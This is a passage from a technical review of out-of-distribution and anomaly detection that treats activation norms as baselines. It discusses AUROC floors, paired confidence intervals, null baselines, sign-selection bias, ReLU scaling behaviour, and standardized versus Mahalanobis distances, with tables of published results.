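| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.340 | 0.457 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.765 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| L2 norm | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.404 |
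| PCA error | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.572 |
| Range check | 0.231 | 0.101 | 0.132 |
| Random guessing | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.080 |

The norm beat five of the seven published detectors on SWaT but lost to six of them on SMD. It failed almost completely on four blood-pressure recordings, with F1 scores between 0.011 and 0.061. Each vector in these recordings holds a few successive values of a single signal, and the anomalies are inserted sine waves or random numbers, which needn't be larger than a normal pulse.

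The range check flags any reading outside the range seen in training. Sarfraz and colleagues describe it as the minimum that any advanced method should surpass, but on the water data it is hardly better than guessing, so surpassing it there is little evidence that a detector works well. They also warn that SWaT is a flawed benchmark. Like earlier papers, they pick each method's best threshold on the test data, which makes the F1 scores optimistic, although they do this for every method in the table.

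### Two meanings of "lower bound"

The term "lower bound", when applied to the norm, can refer either to a mathematical fact about the features or to a standard that a new detector ought to meet.

The mathematical bound concerns how separable the ID and OOD features are. The norm is a function of h, so the best possible detector that reads h could simply use the norm as its score. Its AUROC therefore can't be lower than the norm's. Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, give the ideal score as a ratio of two probability densities. Applied to features, it is

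ideal score(h) = p_OOD(h) / p_ID(h)

No score computed from h catches more OOD inputs than the ideal score at the same false alarm rate. So if the norm has an AUROC of 0.86, the ideal score has at least 0.86. The ideal score has at least 0.8 when the norm has only 0.2, because the negated norm is also a function of h and has an AUROC of 0.8.

The bound applies only to detectors that use the same features. A norm measured before pooling, such as FeatureNorm, puts no bound on detectors that use pooled features, because pooling may have removed the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. The bound is also on the true AUROC, which a small test set estimates only roughly.

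Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate the same ceiling differently in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They train a linear classifier on labeled ID and OOD features, which no real detector would have, and use its AUROC to estimate the best possible AUROC. They call 1 minus this AUROC the irreducible error.

However, a linear classifier can miss what a norm detects. Suppose the ID vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and the OOD vectors lie on a circle of radius 3. No straight line separates the circles, but the norm separates them perfectly. If the norm beats the linear classifier, the irreducible error must be smaller than the classifier's error. The problem is milder for ReLU features, because a linear classifier can compute their L1 norm.

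The norm is a floor in the sense that a more complex detector should score at least as well, though it may not. On SWaT, the Anomaly Transformer scored 0.765, below the norm's 0.782. A detector fitted only to ID data can ignore vector length or misuse it, as the ordinary Mahalanobis distance does when it accepts short vectors as normal.

Neither meaning guarantees a minimum performance for any particular detector. If the norm has an AUROC of 0.86, some function of h reaches 0.86, but another detector that uses the same h may still have an AUROC of 0.5.

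### Strong norms, weak norms and ties

A high AUROC for the norm may mean that the benchmark is easy. The norm ignores which entries are active, so another detector's success on the same benchmark isn't evidence that it can do anything harder. The in-distribution and out-of-distribution images may also differ in some way the evaluator didn't intend to test. For example, FeatureNorm may succeed on house numbers partly because those pictures are plain.

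An evaluator can check for such a confound by matching the two groups on the suspected property (in text, often the number of words) and measuring the AUROC again. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5, the property probably explains the result. If it stays high, the norm may reflect the intended difference or another unmatched property.

A low AUROC for the norm is harder to interpret. Begon and Geurts trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, three times each from different random starting weights, and tested several scores. In the table, the angle score is the cosine distance between the feature vector and the weight vector of the predicted class. For the norm, short feature vectors count as OOD.

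| OOD images | Norm, ResNet-50 | Norm, DenseNet-121 | Angle, DenseNet-121 | Maximum softmax, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.855 | 0.652 | 0.965 | 0.931 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.923 | 0.444 | 0.947 | 0.858 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.802 | 0.468 | 0.897 | 0.855 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.825 | 0.490 | 0.919 | 0.885 |

On the DenseNet, the norm is close to chance for three of the four sets. The angle score uses the same features and detects Tiny ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.897, so the features contain plenty of information that the norm does not capture. Here the norm is a very loose bound on separability. It is also a poor floor, because a new detector with an AUROC of 0.60 would easily exceed it and still be much worse than the maximum softmax probability.

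If a new detector is only as accurate as the norm, its accuracy does not justify its extra complexity. Other benefits might, but its developers have to demonstrate them separately. For example, the detector might catch inputs that the norm misses, so that the two work better together, or it might show which part of an image is unusual.

### What a gain of 0.03 is worth

In a hypothetical comparison, the norm has an AUROC of 0.86 and a new detector has 0.89. The gain of 0.03 removes 21% of the norm's remaining error, which is 1 − 0.86 = 0.14. The same gain would remove 75% of the remaining error if the norm started at 0.96, but only 7% if it started at 0.56.

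The percentage assumes that a perfect AUROC is possible. If the ideal score for these features reached only 0.92, there would be 0.06 to gain, and the new detector would have gained half of that.

The gain may also be due to chance in which inputs were in the test set. With 200 ID and 200 OOD inputs, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.90 for the norm and 0.86 to 0.92 for the detector. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the gain is real, because both methods were tested on the same inputs and probably make errors on many of the same ones.

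The comparison depends on the interval for the difference between the two AUROCs. The evaluator draws inputs at random from the test set, with replacement, computes both AUROCs on the same draw, and records the difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a paired interval. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8 across draws, this interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.05, and the gain is probably real. Treating the two results as independent would give −0.02 to 0.08, which leaves open whether there is any gain.

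*MIRTO* (2026), an evaluation protocol for detecting abnormal tissue in brain scans, reports the z-scored brightness of each point in a T2 scan, a type of MRI, as a floor. The hypothesis was that the floor would come within 0.05 of at least one trained model on the Dice score, which measures overlap between the marked region and the true one, when all methods had the same volume budget of 20 cm³. The results did not support this, as even the closest model, AnomalyDINO, beat the floor by 0.098, with an interval of 0.076 to 0.119.

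Results were more mixed for FLAIR, another type of scan. Its z-scored brightness beat AnomalyDINO on every measure. It also had a higher AUROC than each of the other three models when the researchers averaged over patients, but not when they pooled points from all patients. This is probably because z-scoring within each patient keeps the ranking inside that patient but doesn't put different patients on a common scale. A fair floor uses no more information than the detector it tests, and the models never receive FLAIR scans, so this comparison doesn't show that they failed to use information they had.

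### Floors in order of what they need

Floors differ in how much they need beyond the input. The last column of this table is for feature vectors with 2,048 entries and a classifier with 1,000 classes.

| What the floor needs | Example | Stored ID statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network | Raw norm, with the sign fixed in advance | None |
| ID means and standard deviations | Standardized norm | 4,096 |
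| Classifier outputs | Maximum softmax probability | None |
| Class means and a full covariance matrix | Mahalanobis distance | About 4.1 million |

Begon and Geurts studied sample-free detection, in which the user has the network's weights and structure but no ID or OOD examples. This can happen when privacy rules protect medical records, when a company won't share its data, or when the data are lost or too large to distribute. Begon and Geurts included the norm among their scores but expected it to be insufficient alone, because a long vector may raise the logits of all classes at once. On average it ranked between 13th and 18th of 20 methods, depending on the network and training data.

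A few scores of this kind don't use length. *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, a forum post, proposes nudging the input and measuring how much the direction of a hidden vector changes. The idea is that a network devotes more of its representation to familiar inputs, so the same nudge should change the direction of their vectors more. The evidence is informal, and one commenter objected that sensitivity can also vary a lot among familiar inputs.

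A user without data may still have ID statistics, because many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which store each channel's mean and standard deviation from training. Begon and Geurts use these to standardize each channel, average it over positions, square the result, and average over channels. The score is closely related to the standardized norm and should be near zero for ID images.

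With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 1.000 on random noise and 0.803 on house numbers, but only 0.342 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.227 on scenes. It seems to detect little besides gross differences in image statistics.

The maximum softmax probability needs no ID sample either, but it needs a classifier, and a network trained without labels may not have one. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a simple baseline, and researchers have had to compare most later detectors with it. Li and colleagues still describe it as highly competitive on newer benchmarks and use it as their main example of a logit-based detector.

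The Mahalanobis distance needs the most ID data of the four. It is a stronger floor on most large classifiers if the evaluator first divides the features by their norm.

Which floors are relevant depends on the data a detector uses. If it uses ID data, it should beat the standardized norm and the Mahalanobis distance as well as the raw norm, because both can use the same data. If it trains on OOD examples, the evaluator should compare it with a linear classifier trained on the same examples. Begon and Geurts included a supervised classifier of this kind for reference, and it reached 0.920 on Tiny ImageNet with the DenseNet.

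### Null baselines

Unlike a floor, which shows how well a simple score performs, a null baseline shows what AUROC a detector gets when there is nothing to detect. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) use a null baseline in *OOD-RL-Bench* to test detectors for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions. Their program lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduce a fault, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine control, at step 166 of a 500-step episode, and each detector scores every step.

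Comparing a detector's scores from before and after a fault can mislead, because a spacecraft behaves differently near the ground than high above it, and the scores may rise over time even in a normal episode. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues take episodes without any fault and label the later steps as anomalous anyway. A detector that doesn't respond to time should get an AUROC of about 0.5. Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, got 0.812.

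They then instead compared the scores after the fault with scores from the same time steps of a fault-free episode that started from the same random seed. Since both groups cover the same steps, a drift over time can no longer separate them.

| Detector | AUROC, before against after | AUROC, time-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.901 | 0.539 |
| PEDM | 0.935 | 0.874 |

The AUROC of PEDM, which scores how badly a learned model predicts the next state, fell somewhat, but PEDM remained the best of the eight detectors. The Lyapunov detector lost nearly all of its apparent skill. Subtracting the null result and adding 0.5 back would have given it an AUROC of about 0.59, which is still too high. AUROCs are not additive in general, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the subtraction only as a diagnostic.

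A time trend can also make a detector look worse than it is. A density-based detector had a null AUROC of only 0.376 because its scores tended to fall toward the end of normal episodes.

These results come from one simulated task, one trained program and 20 episodes per type of fault. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes time-matched comparisons of 15 detectors in six environments. A detector based on nonlinear dynamics, the same family as the Lyapunov score, was again weak and came last with 0.630. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.827, compared with 0.649 in the spacecraft experiment. Researchers therefore can't apply a floor from one benchmark to another.

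None of these detectors uses hidden activations, but the check works for any score, including the norm. It is most useful when the labels correlate with time or position, because an activation norm may drift too.

Random guessing can serve as a null baseline for a metric. Many papers on sensor data count a whole anomalous period as detected if the detector flags any moment in it. Under this rule, Sarfraz and colleagues found that random guessing had an F1 of 0.963 on SWaT, higher than any detector they tested. The ordinary F1 for the same guesses was 0.218.

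### Why the test labels must not choose the sign

If the evaluator tries both directions of the norm on the test set and keeps the better one, the floor will be too high. The *Frequently asked questions* for pROC, a widely used R package for ROC curves, describes this effect. By default, pROC picks the direction from the medians of the two groups. On randomized data, where the true AUROC is 0.5, the average AUROC then comes out above 0.5. The function's documentation on RDocumentation tells users to set the direction explicitly when they resample or randomize data.

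The size of the bias depends on the test set. With 50 ID and 50 OOD inputs, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. Always keeping the better direction raises the average to about 0.55. Choosing the best of 24 layers as well would raise it to about 0.63 if the layers gave independent results. Real layers are correlated, so the bias would be smaller, but a new detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 could still appear worse than a norm that contains no information.

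Fixing the wrong direction in advance makes the floor too low. One of Begon and Geurts's batch-normalization scores had an AUROC of 0.047 on house numbers. With the opposite sign it would have been 0.953, but they point out that a user without data can't know this and has to discard the score. The 0.953 is a high lower bound on how well the network's activations can separate the groups, but with the declared sign the score sets a floor that almost any detector would clear.

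The direction can even change between training runs. On random noise, the ResNet-50's norm had an average AUROC of 0.540 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.330. The norm must have scored noise as clearly unfamiliar in at least one run and clearly familiar in another, though the runs differed only in random initialization and the order of the training data.

An evaluator can take the sign from earlier results on similar networks or from validation data that share no categories with the test set. If neither is available, an honest evaluator reports the results for both signs and does not present the better one as a working detector.

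### The objection that the norm is too easy to beat

A weak floor can make a new method look better than it is. On Tiny ImageNet, a detector with an AUROC of just 0.77 would improve on the DenseNet norm by 0.30 but still be worse than the maximum softmax probability. A detector can also beat the norm but not a slightly better simple score. On SWaT, GDN beats the norm by 0.028 but does worse than the PCA error, which approximates each reading by a few main directions of the training data and uses the remainder to compute the score. The PCA error beat all seven published detectors on SWaT, WADI and SMD.

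The norm is still worth including because some published detectors fail to beat it, which is informative. But the objection is correct that the norm isn't enough on its own, since beating it tells us little. Evaluations should also include stronger floors with similar requirements. Begon and Geurts built one that still needs no data by z-scoring most of their individual scores against random noise images instead of ID images and adding them up. On the DenseNet with Tiny ImageNet, this sum has an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.468 for the norm.

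### What to report with a floor

Since two evaluators can compute quite different norms, a report should give:

- the layer, the type of norm and the method of pooling, with the same features for the floor and the detector wherever possible;
- the direction, and the data or earlier work that determined it;
- the number of ID and OOD inputs, and a result for each OOD set, because an average would hide the difference between 0.923 on digits and 0.802 on Tiny ImageNet for the same ResNet-50;
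- the spread over several training runs, if the evaluator can retrain the network;
- a paired interval for the difference between the detector and the floor;
- a null baseline, if the labels follow time or position;
- the strongest simple score that uses the same information as the new detector.

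## Whether unfamiliar inputs have smaller or larger norms

An evaluator using a one-sided norm score has to decide in advance whether small or large norms indicate unfamiliar inputs. But there are good reasons to expect small norms from some unfamiliar inputs and large norms from others, and a single network can produce both.

### Inputs that lack familiar patterns

The familiarity hypothesis and Park and colleagues' hidden-classifier argument both predict small feature norms for inputs that lack the patterns a classifier has learned. Regmi and colleagues reason the same way about ReLU features. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) uses this reasoning to justify the L2 norm as a score, but combines the norm with other measurements on the expectation that any single one will weaken as the number of classes grows.

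Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that OOD inputs of bounded size cluster around one point in feature space, and they flag inputs that land close to it. If that point is near zero, their score is roughly the feature norm, and short vectors count as unfamiliar. The finding covers only inputs of bounded size, so an input with enormous values may land far from the cluster and be classified as familiar.

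### Multiplying the input by ten

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), because both sides equal cz when z is positive and zero otherwise. A layer without biases computes ReLU(Wx), so multiplying its input by ten gives

ReLU(W(10x)) = ReLU(10 × Wx) = 10 × ReLU(Wx)

The next layer receives a vector ten times as long, so its output is also ten times as long. Convolutions, pooling and residual connections preserve this factor too. The feature vector at every layer therefore keeps its direction, and its norm is ten times what it was for the original input. A detector that divides features by their length, such as Mahalanobis++, can't detect the change in such a network. Similarly, an input a tenth as large gives a norm a tenth as large, and an input of zeros gives a norm of zero.

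With biases, a unit's output is no longer exactly proportional to its input. If a unit has weight 1 and bias −5, raising the input from 6 to 60 raises the output from 1 to 55. If it has weight −1 and bias 5, raising the input from 3 to 30 lowers the output from 2 to 0. As the input is scaled up, some outputs therefore grow by a larger factor than the input while others drop to zero, and the norm may fall at first.

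Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove what happens eventually. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the same units stay active. As the factor α grows, the scaled input αx ends up in one region and never leaves it. From then on,

h(αx) = α × Vx + a

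where V and a are fixed for that region. The norm then grows in proportion to α for large α, unless Vx is zero, which happens if every unit has switched off.

The same result implies that, under a mild condition on the weights, the classifier's top probability approaches 1 for almost every input scaled in this way. Both the maximum softmax probability and a score that flags short vectors would then rate the most extreme inputs as the most familiar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an extra class for such inputs. Its logit is a sum of squared features with positive weights. If those weights were equal, the logit would be proportional to the squared L2 norm, so long vectors would count as unfamiliar.

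After training, batch normalization standardizes each channel with its stored mean and standard deviation. This is the same as multiplying by a fixed weight and adding a fixed bias, so large inputs still give large activations. It can also magnify values that are only moderately unusual. If a channel has an ID mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 2 is standardized to 10. Yu and colleagues partly attribute the large norms of OOD images in the last block of a ResNet to this effect.

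Layer normalization instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the vector it processes. Multiplying the vector by ten multiplies both by ten, so the factor cancels, and (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) produce practically identical outputs. A norm measured after such a layer is therefore bounded, however large the input.

### Extreme activations in medical and other tables

Hein and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum. Values in many tables of measurements have no such limit. For example, a patient's weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is 1,000 times too large.

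Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, designed a score for this kind of input. It measures only the part of each penultimate activation above a threshold τ:

g(h) = √( sum over i of max(hᵢ − τ, 0)² )

With τ = 5, the vector (4, 4, 4, 4) scores 0 and (0, 0, 0, 7) scores 2, although their L2 norms are 8 and 7, respectively. Unlike a plain norm that flags long vectors, the score can therefore flag a fairly short vector with one unusually large entry.

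The final score is f + λg, where f is an existing detector's score. Both τ and λ are set using ID validation data. The threshold τ is 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of the activations for tabular data and 1.1 times the 99.999th percentile for images. The weight λ gives the two terms the same average size on ID data. It is undefined if no validation activation exceeds τ.

A theorem supports the choice of the penultimate layer. If scaling an input drives the top probability to 1, some logit must grow without limit. Each logit is a fixed weighted sum of penultimate activations, so at least one activation must also grow without limit. The theorem covers only inputs that make the classifier overconfident, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues warn that g alone would miss other unfamiliar inputs.

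They tested the method on five tabular datasets: two sets of intensive-care records, features from eye examinations for diabetic retinopathy, measurements of dry beans, and chemical tests of wine. To make OOD inputs, they multiplied one variable by a factor and repeated this for up to 50 variables. The next table shows AUROCs on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from several US hospitals. Each arrow goes from the original detector's AUROC to its AUROC with g added.

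| Network and detector | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, maximum softmax | 0.479 → 0.695 | 0.306 → 0.873 | 0.132 → 0.936 |
| ResNet, GradNorm | 0.371 → 0.665 | 0.173 → 0.849 | 0.072 → 0.934 |
| ResNet, Mahalanobis | 0.778 → 0.776 | 0.917 → 0.918 | 0.936 → 0.936 |
| Transformer, maximum softmax | 0.517 → 0.525 | 0.561 → 0.583 | 0.717 → 0.735 |

GradNorm's results are the most direct evidence on whether unfamiliar inputs have smaller or larger norms, because its score is the L1 norm times an output term and it treats large values as familiar. At a factor of 1,000, it almost always ranks unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones, and reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.928. The Mahalanobis distance needs no sign change because it already treats large norms as unfamiliar.

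The transformer is much less affected. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to its attention mechanism and activation functions, which break the piecewise-linear structure that the proofs assume. Layer normalization, which transformers typically use, may also contribute.

The experiments include one realistic shift, between the two sets of intensive-care records, eICU and MIMIC-IV. Each serves as OOD data for a network trained on the other. Adding g raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability by an average of 41.1% and brought every detector's AUROC above 0.5. The gains were larger for the network trained on MIMIC-IV, whose records come from a single medical center. Extreme activations can therefore occur without artificial scaling, at least in tabular data.

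Adding g rarely improved detection on ordinary photographs. With a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.880 to 0.993 on scaled images, but only from 0.884 to 0.887 on images from other collections. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the AUROC on other collections rose from 0.750 to 0.751. The improvement on other collections was larger for a plain ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, from 0.775 to 0.899.

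Azizmalayeri and colleagues also replaced the L2 norm in g with the L1 norm or with a count of the activations above τ. The AUROCs changed by at most 0.002, so performance seems to depend mostly on how many activations exceed τ and hardly at all on how far they exceed it. Since they always add g to another detector, their results don't show how well g works alone.

### Both directions in image classifiers

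The scaling argument doesn't explain every long vector. Müller and Hein often found longer vectors for natural OOD photographs than for ImageNet images, even though the photographs' pixels were within the normal range. The pattern held for networks with and without pretraining on a larger dataset, so pretraining alone can't be the cause.

Results in *DAVIS* suggest that the direction may also depend on the network. Averaged over five OOD sets, GradNorm has an AUROC of 0.822 on the transformer Swin-B and 0.396 on ConvNeXt-B. ASH-S, a detector that removes most activations and enlarges the rest, shows the reverse, with 0.165 on Swin-B and 0.860 on ConvNeXt-B. Choosing the sign of either score to suit one of these networks would therefore make it worse than chance on the other. Both scores also use the logits, so the norm may not cause the reversal.

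Whether unfamiliar inputs have smaller or larger norms can depend on the layer. In Yu and colleagues' networks, images more complex than those in CIFAR-10 had larger norms in the early blocks but not in the deeper ones.

### One-sided and two-sided scores on the same norms

Suppose ID norms follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. One group of OOD inputs has norms around 7 and another has norms around 14, both with the same standard deviation as the ID norms. The two-sided score is the norm's distance from 10.

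For the group near 7, the difference between a random ID norm and a random OOD norm has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2. It is positive with probability 0.983, which is the AUROC when short vectors count as unfamiliar. If p is the AUROC with the correct sign, the two-sided AUROC in this example is

p² + (1 − p)²

If x is the ID norm and y is the OOD norm, the OOD input is farther from 10 when (y − x)(y + x − 20) is positive, which happens when both factors have the same sign. The factors are independent here, and each has the expected sign with probability p, which gives the formula.

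| OOD inputs | Short is unfamiliar | Long is unfamiliar | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms near 7 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.967 |
| Norms near 14 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.981 |
| Norms near 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

On the mixture, each one-sided score succeeds on one group and fails on the other, so its AUROC averages out close to chance. An evaluator who saw only this average might conclude that the norm is uninformative, even though the two-sided score separates both groups from familiar inputs almost perfectly.

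The two-sided score is less accurate than the one-sided score when OOD norms shift in only one direction. For the group near 7, AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.967, which nearly doubles the remaining error. FPR95 rises from 8.8% to 14.9% because half of the 5% false alarms now come from unusually long ID vectors. The loss is greater when the groups are harder to tell apart. If the OOD norms centered on 9 instead of 7, AUROC would fall from 0.760 to 0.635.

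No version of the score detects OOD inputs whose norms follow the ID distribution. If a third of the OOD inputs have norms near 7, a third near 14, and a third near 10 like the ID inputs, the two-sided AUROC drops to 0.82. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of the OOD inputs with norms near 10.

Real ID norms may also be skewed. If they have a long right tail, most false alarms from a symmetric two-sided score come from vectors with large norms. An evaluator can instead set separate limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ID norms.

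### Choosing the direction before any OOD data arrive

Altering in-distribution inputs and measuring their norms again can give some evidence of whether unfamiliar inputs have smaller or larger norms. Multiplying a variable by ten shows whether large inputs still produce feature vectors with large norms after passing through the network's biases and normalization layers. Adding noise, blurring images or shuffling their parts tests other kinds of change.

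The closest published procedure seems to be Yu and colleagues' comparison of training images with shuffled copies. They use it to choose a block, and they assume that unfamiliar images have shorter vectors. The same measurement could test that assumption. If the average ratio of original to shuffled norms in a block is clearly below 1, the shuffled copies tend to have longer vectors, which is evidence that unfamiliar inputs have larger norms in that block. Yu and colleagues didn't check whether the ratio predicts if real OOD images have larger or smaller norms.

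For a convincing test, the experimenter would have to fix the sign for each of many networks from altered ID inputs alone, before measuring the AUROC on several real OOD sets. The altered inputs would also have to resemble the OOD inputs that matter. On many of Müller and Hein's networks, using noise images would give the sign for smaller norms, which would be wrong for natural photographs.

For the same reason, testing the network alone can't show whether every kind of OOD input will have a smaller or larger norm. Someone who mainly expects unit errors in a table can reasonably flag large norms, after checking that the network's activation norm grows with the input. Without such knowledge, the two-sided score is safer, though it is somewhat less accurate if the OOD norms are all smaller or all larger than usual.

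## What standardizing against in-distribution statistics adds

The standardized norm measures distance from the center of the ID data instead of from zero, so unusually weak and unusually strong activations both raise it. This seems to avoid the choice between flagging short and long vectors. But unfamiliar inputs can lie closer to the center than familiar ones, so even with this score, a large value doesn't always mean an unfamiliar input.

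### A Mahalanobis distance without correlations

With a single mean μ and a single covariance matrix Σ for all ID data, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The diagonal of Σ holds the variances of the individual units, σ₁² to σ_d², and the other entries hold the covariances between units. Setting the covariances to zero leaves a diagonal matrix, whose inverse has 1/σ₁² to 1/σ_d² on its diagonal. The product then becomes

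((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((h_d − μ_d)/σ_d)²

The sum of the squared standardized features is the square of the standardized norm, so the two have the same AUROC. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) call the standardized norm the standardized Euclidean distance in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*.

Two more simplifications reduce the score to the raw norm. If all units have the same standard deviation, the score ranks inputs by their Euclidean distance from the mean, a special case that *Transfer Learning Gaussian Anomaly Detection by Fine-tuning Representations* (2021) also derives. If the means are zero as well, it ranks them by the raw L2 norm, and inputs with larger norms count as less familiar.

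| Score | What it takes into account | Stored numbers for 2,048 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Raw norm | Nothing beyond the input | 0 |
| Distance from the mean | ID means | 2,048 |
| Standardized norm | ID means and variances | 4,096 |
| Single-mean Mahalanobis distance | ID means, variances and correlations | About 2.1 million |

Standardizing makes the score sensitive to units that normally vary little. For input A in the earlier example, a shift of only 0.5 in the second entry gave a standardized norm of 5 but barely changed the raw norm.

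### Two units that normally move together

The standardized norm can miss an abnormal combination of normal values. Suppose two units each have an ID mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Inputs with the values (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) have the same standardized norm. Neither value is unusual alone, since about 13% of normally distributed values lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. But the difference between the two units has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the second input's difference of 3 is more than nine standard deviations from the mean.

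For two standardized values a and b with correlation ρ, the full squared distance is

(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

| Input | Standardized norm | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 1.52 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 2.12 | 9.49 |

The standardized norm can't distinguish the two inputs, but the Mahalanobis distance puts the second far outside the normal range. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) shows the same kind of failure in a two-dimensional plot, where the Euclidean distance misses OOD points that the Mahalanobis distance catches.

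Correlated units also count more than once. If ten units all carry the same value, a deviation of two standard deviations in that value adds 40 to the squared standardized norm. A deviation of four standard deviations in an independent unit adds only 16, although it is much rarer. The full distance would in effect count the shared value once, adding 4.

### Classes behind a single mean

A single mean can describe a mixture of classes poorly. In *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019) examined two layers of a network trained on handwritten digits and found that most units responded to three or fewer of the ten classes. The overall mean of such a unit lies between its active and inactive values and may not be typical of any digit.

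An extreme case shows what can go wrong. There are ten equally common classes and ten units. Each unit has the value 5 for its own class and 0 for the other nine, so its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5. An active unit is three standard deviations above its mean and adds 9 to the squared score, while an inactive unit adds 1/9. Every ID input activates exactly one unit, so its squared score is 9 + 9 × 1/9 = 10.

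An unfamiliar input that activates none of the units scores only 10 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1, so the standardized norm ranks it as more normal than every ID input. The raw norm correctly identifies it as unfamiliar if short vectors count as unfamiliar, because its vector has length 0 and the ID vectors have length 5. The familiarity hypothesis predicts inputs like this, which lack the features of any known class.

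Including the correlations would solve only part of the problem. The ten values always add up to 5 on ID data, so the full distance would flag a vector of zeros. But it would miss a vector with 0.5 in every entry, because those entries also add up to 5 and the vector is the ID mean, so its distance is zero. To catch it, a detector needs the class means, as in the class-conditional distance that Müller and Hein examine.

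Classes can differ in variance too. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that when a vision transformer's features for an ImageNet class had above-average variance in one entry, they tended to have it in almost all the others. The standardized norm would therefore raise most of its false alarms on the more variable classes.

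Still, one mean can be enough if the features are good. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) applied the single-mean Mahalanobis distance, with a full covariance matrix and no class labels, to features from pretrained networks. They compared it with ReSCOPED, which trains a model of about eight million parameters on the same features. The table shows average AUROCs for a 200-class subset of ImageNet against two near-OOD sets, using three sizes of the vision transformer DINOv3.

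| Network | Single-mean Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 |

On the largest network, the distance does as well as the trained detector, without any trained weights of its own. Barkley and colleagues found a similar convergence on text. These experiments don't include a diagonal version, so we can't tell from them how the standardized norm would have done.

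### Center and spread

Whether a group of inputs scores high or low on average depends on two quantities. Write zᵢ for the standardized value of unit i, mᵢ for the group's average of zᵢ, and vᵢ for its variance within the group. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

average of zᵢ² = mᵢ² + vᵢ

Adding this up over all the units gives

average squared score = (m₁² + … + m_d²) + (v₁ + … + v_d)

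The first sum is the squared distance from the group's center to the ID center, and the second is the group's total variance, both in standardized units. The identity holds for any distribution shape and any correlations between units. On the ID reference data, every mᵢ is 0 and every vᵢ is 1, so the average is d.

Suppose a layer has nine units and an OOD group's mean is a third of an ID standard deviation above the ID mean in each one. After standardization, this shift adds 9 × 1/9 = 1 to the group's average squared score. If the group's variance in each unit is two thirds of the ID variance, the variance adds another 9 × 2/3 = 6. The average squared score is then 7, compared with 9 for ID data, so the group scores as more normal on average even though its mean has shifted.

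This happens whenever the squared displacement is smaller than the drop in total variance. It is most likely when the ID data are diverse and the OOD group is narrow, for example when the ID data cover a thousand kinds of object and the OOD group only one. Saghir measured reversals on text, where distance scores ranked some OOD groups as more normal than the reference texts.

### Why the averages don't determine the AUROC

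AUROC depends on how individual inputs rank, so it can vary widely even when the average ID and OOD scores stay the same. Suppose nine of ten ID inputs have a squared score of 5 and the tenth has 45, which gives an average of 9. If every OOD input scores 7, each outranks nine of the ten ID inputs, and the AUROC is 0.9 even though the OOD average is lower. If all ID inputs instead score 9, the averages are unchanged but the AUROC is 0.

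If the nine units are independent and normally distributed in both groups, the AUROC is about 0.36. The two groups overlap a lot because the squared ID score has a standard deviation of 4.2, more than twice the gap between the averages. With 900 independent units that have the same shift and variance, the averages are 900 and 700, the ID standard deviation is 42, and the AUROC drops below 0.001. The averages are therefore a better guide to the AUROC in wide layers, as long as the units aren't strongly correlated and a few extreme inputs don't dominate the ID average.

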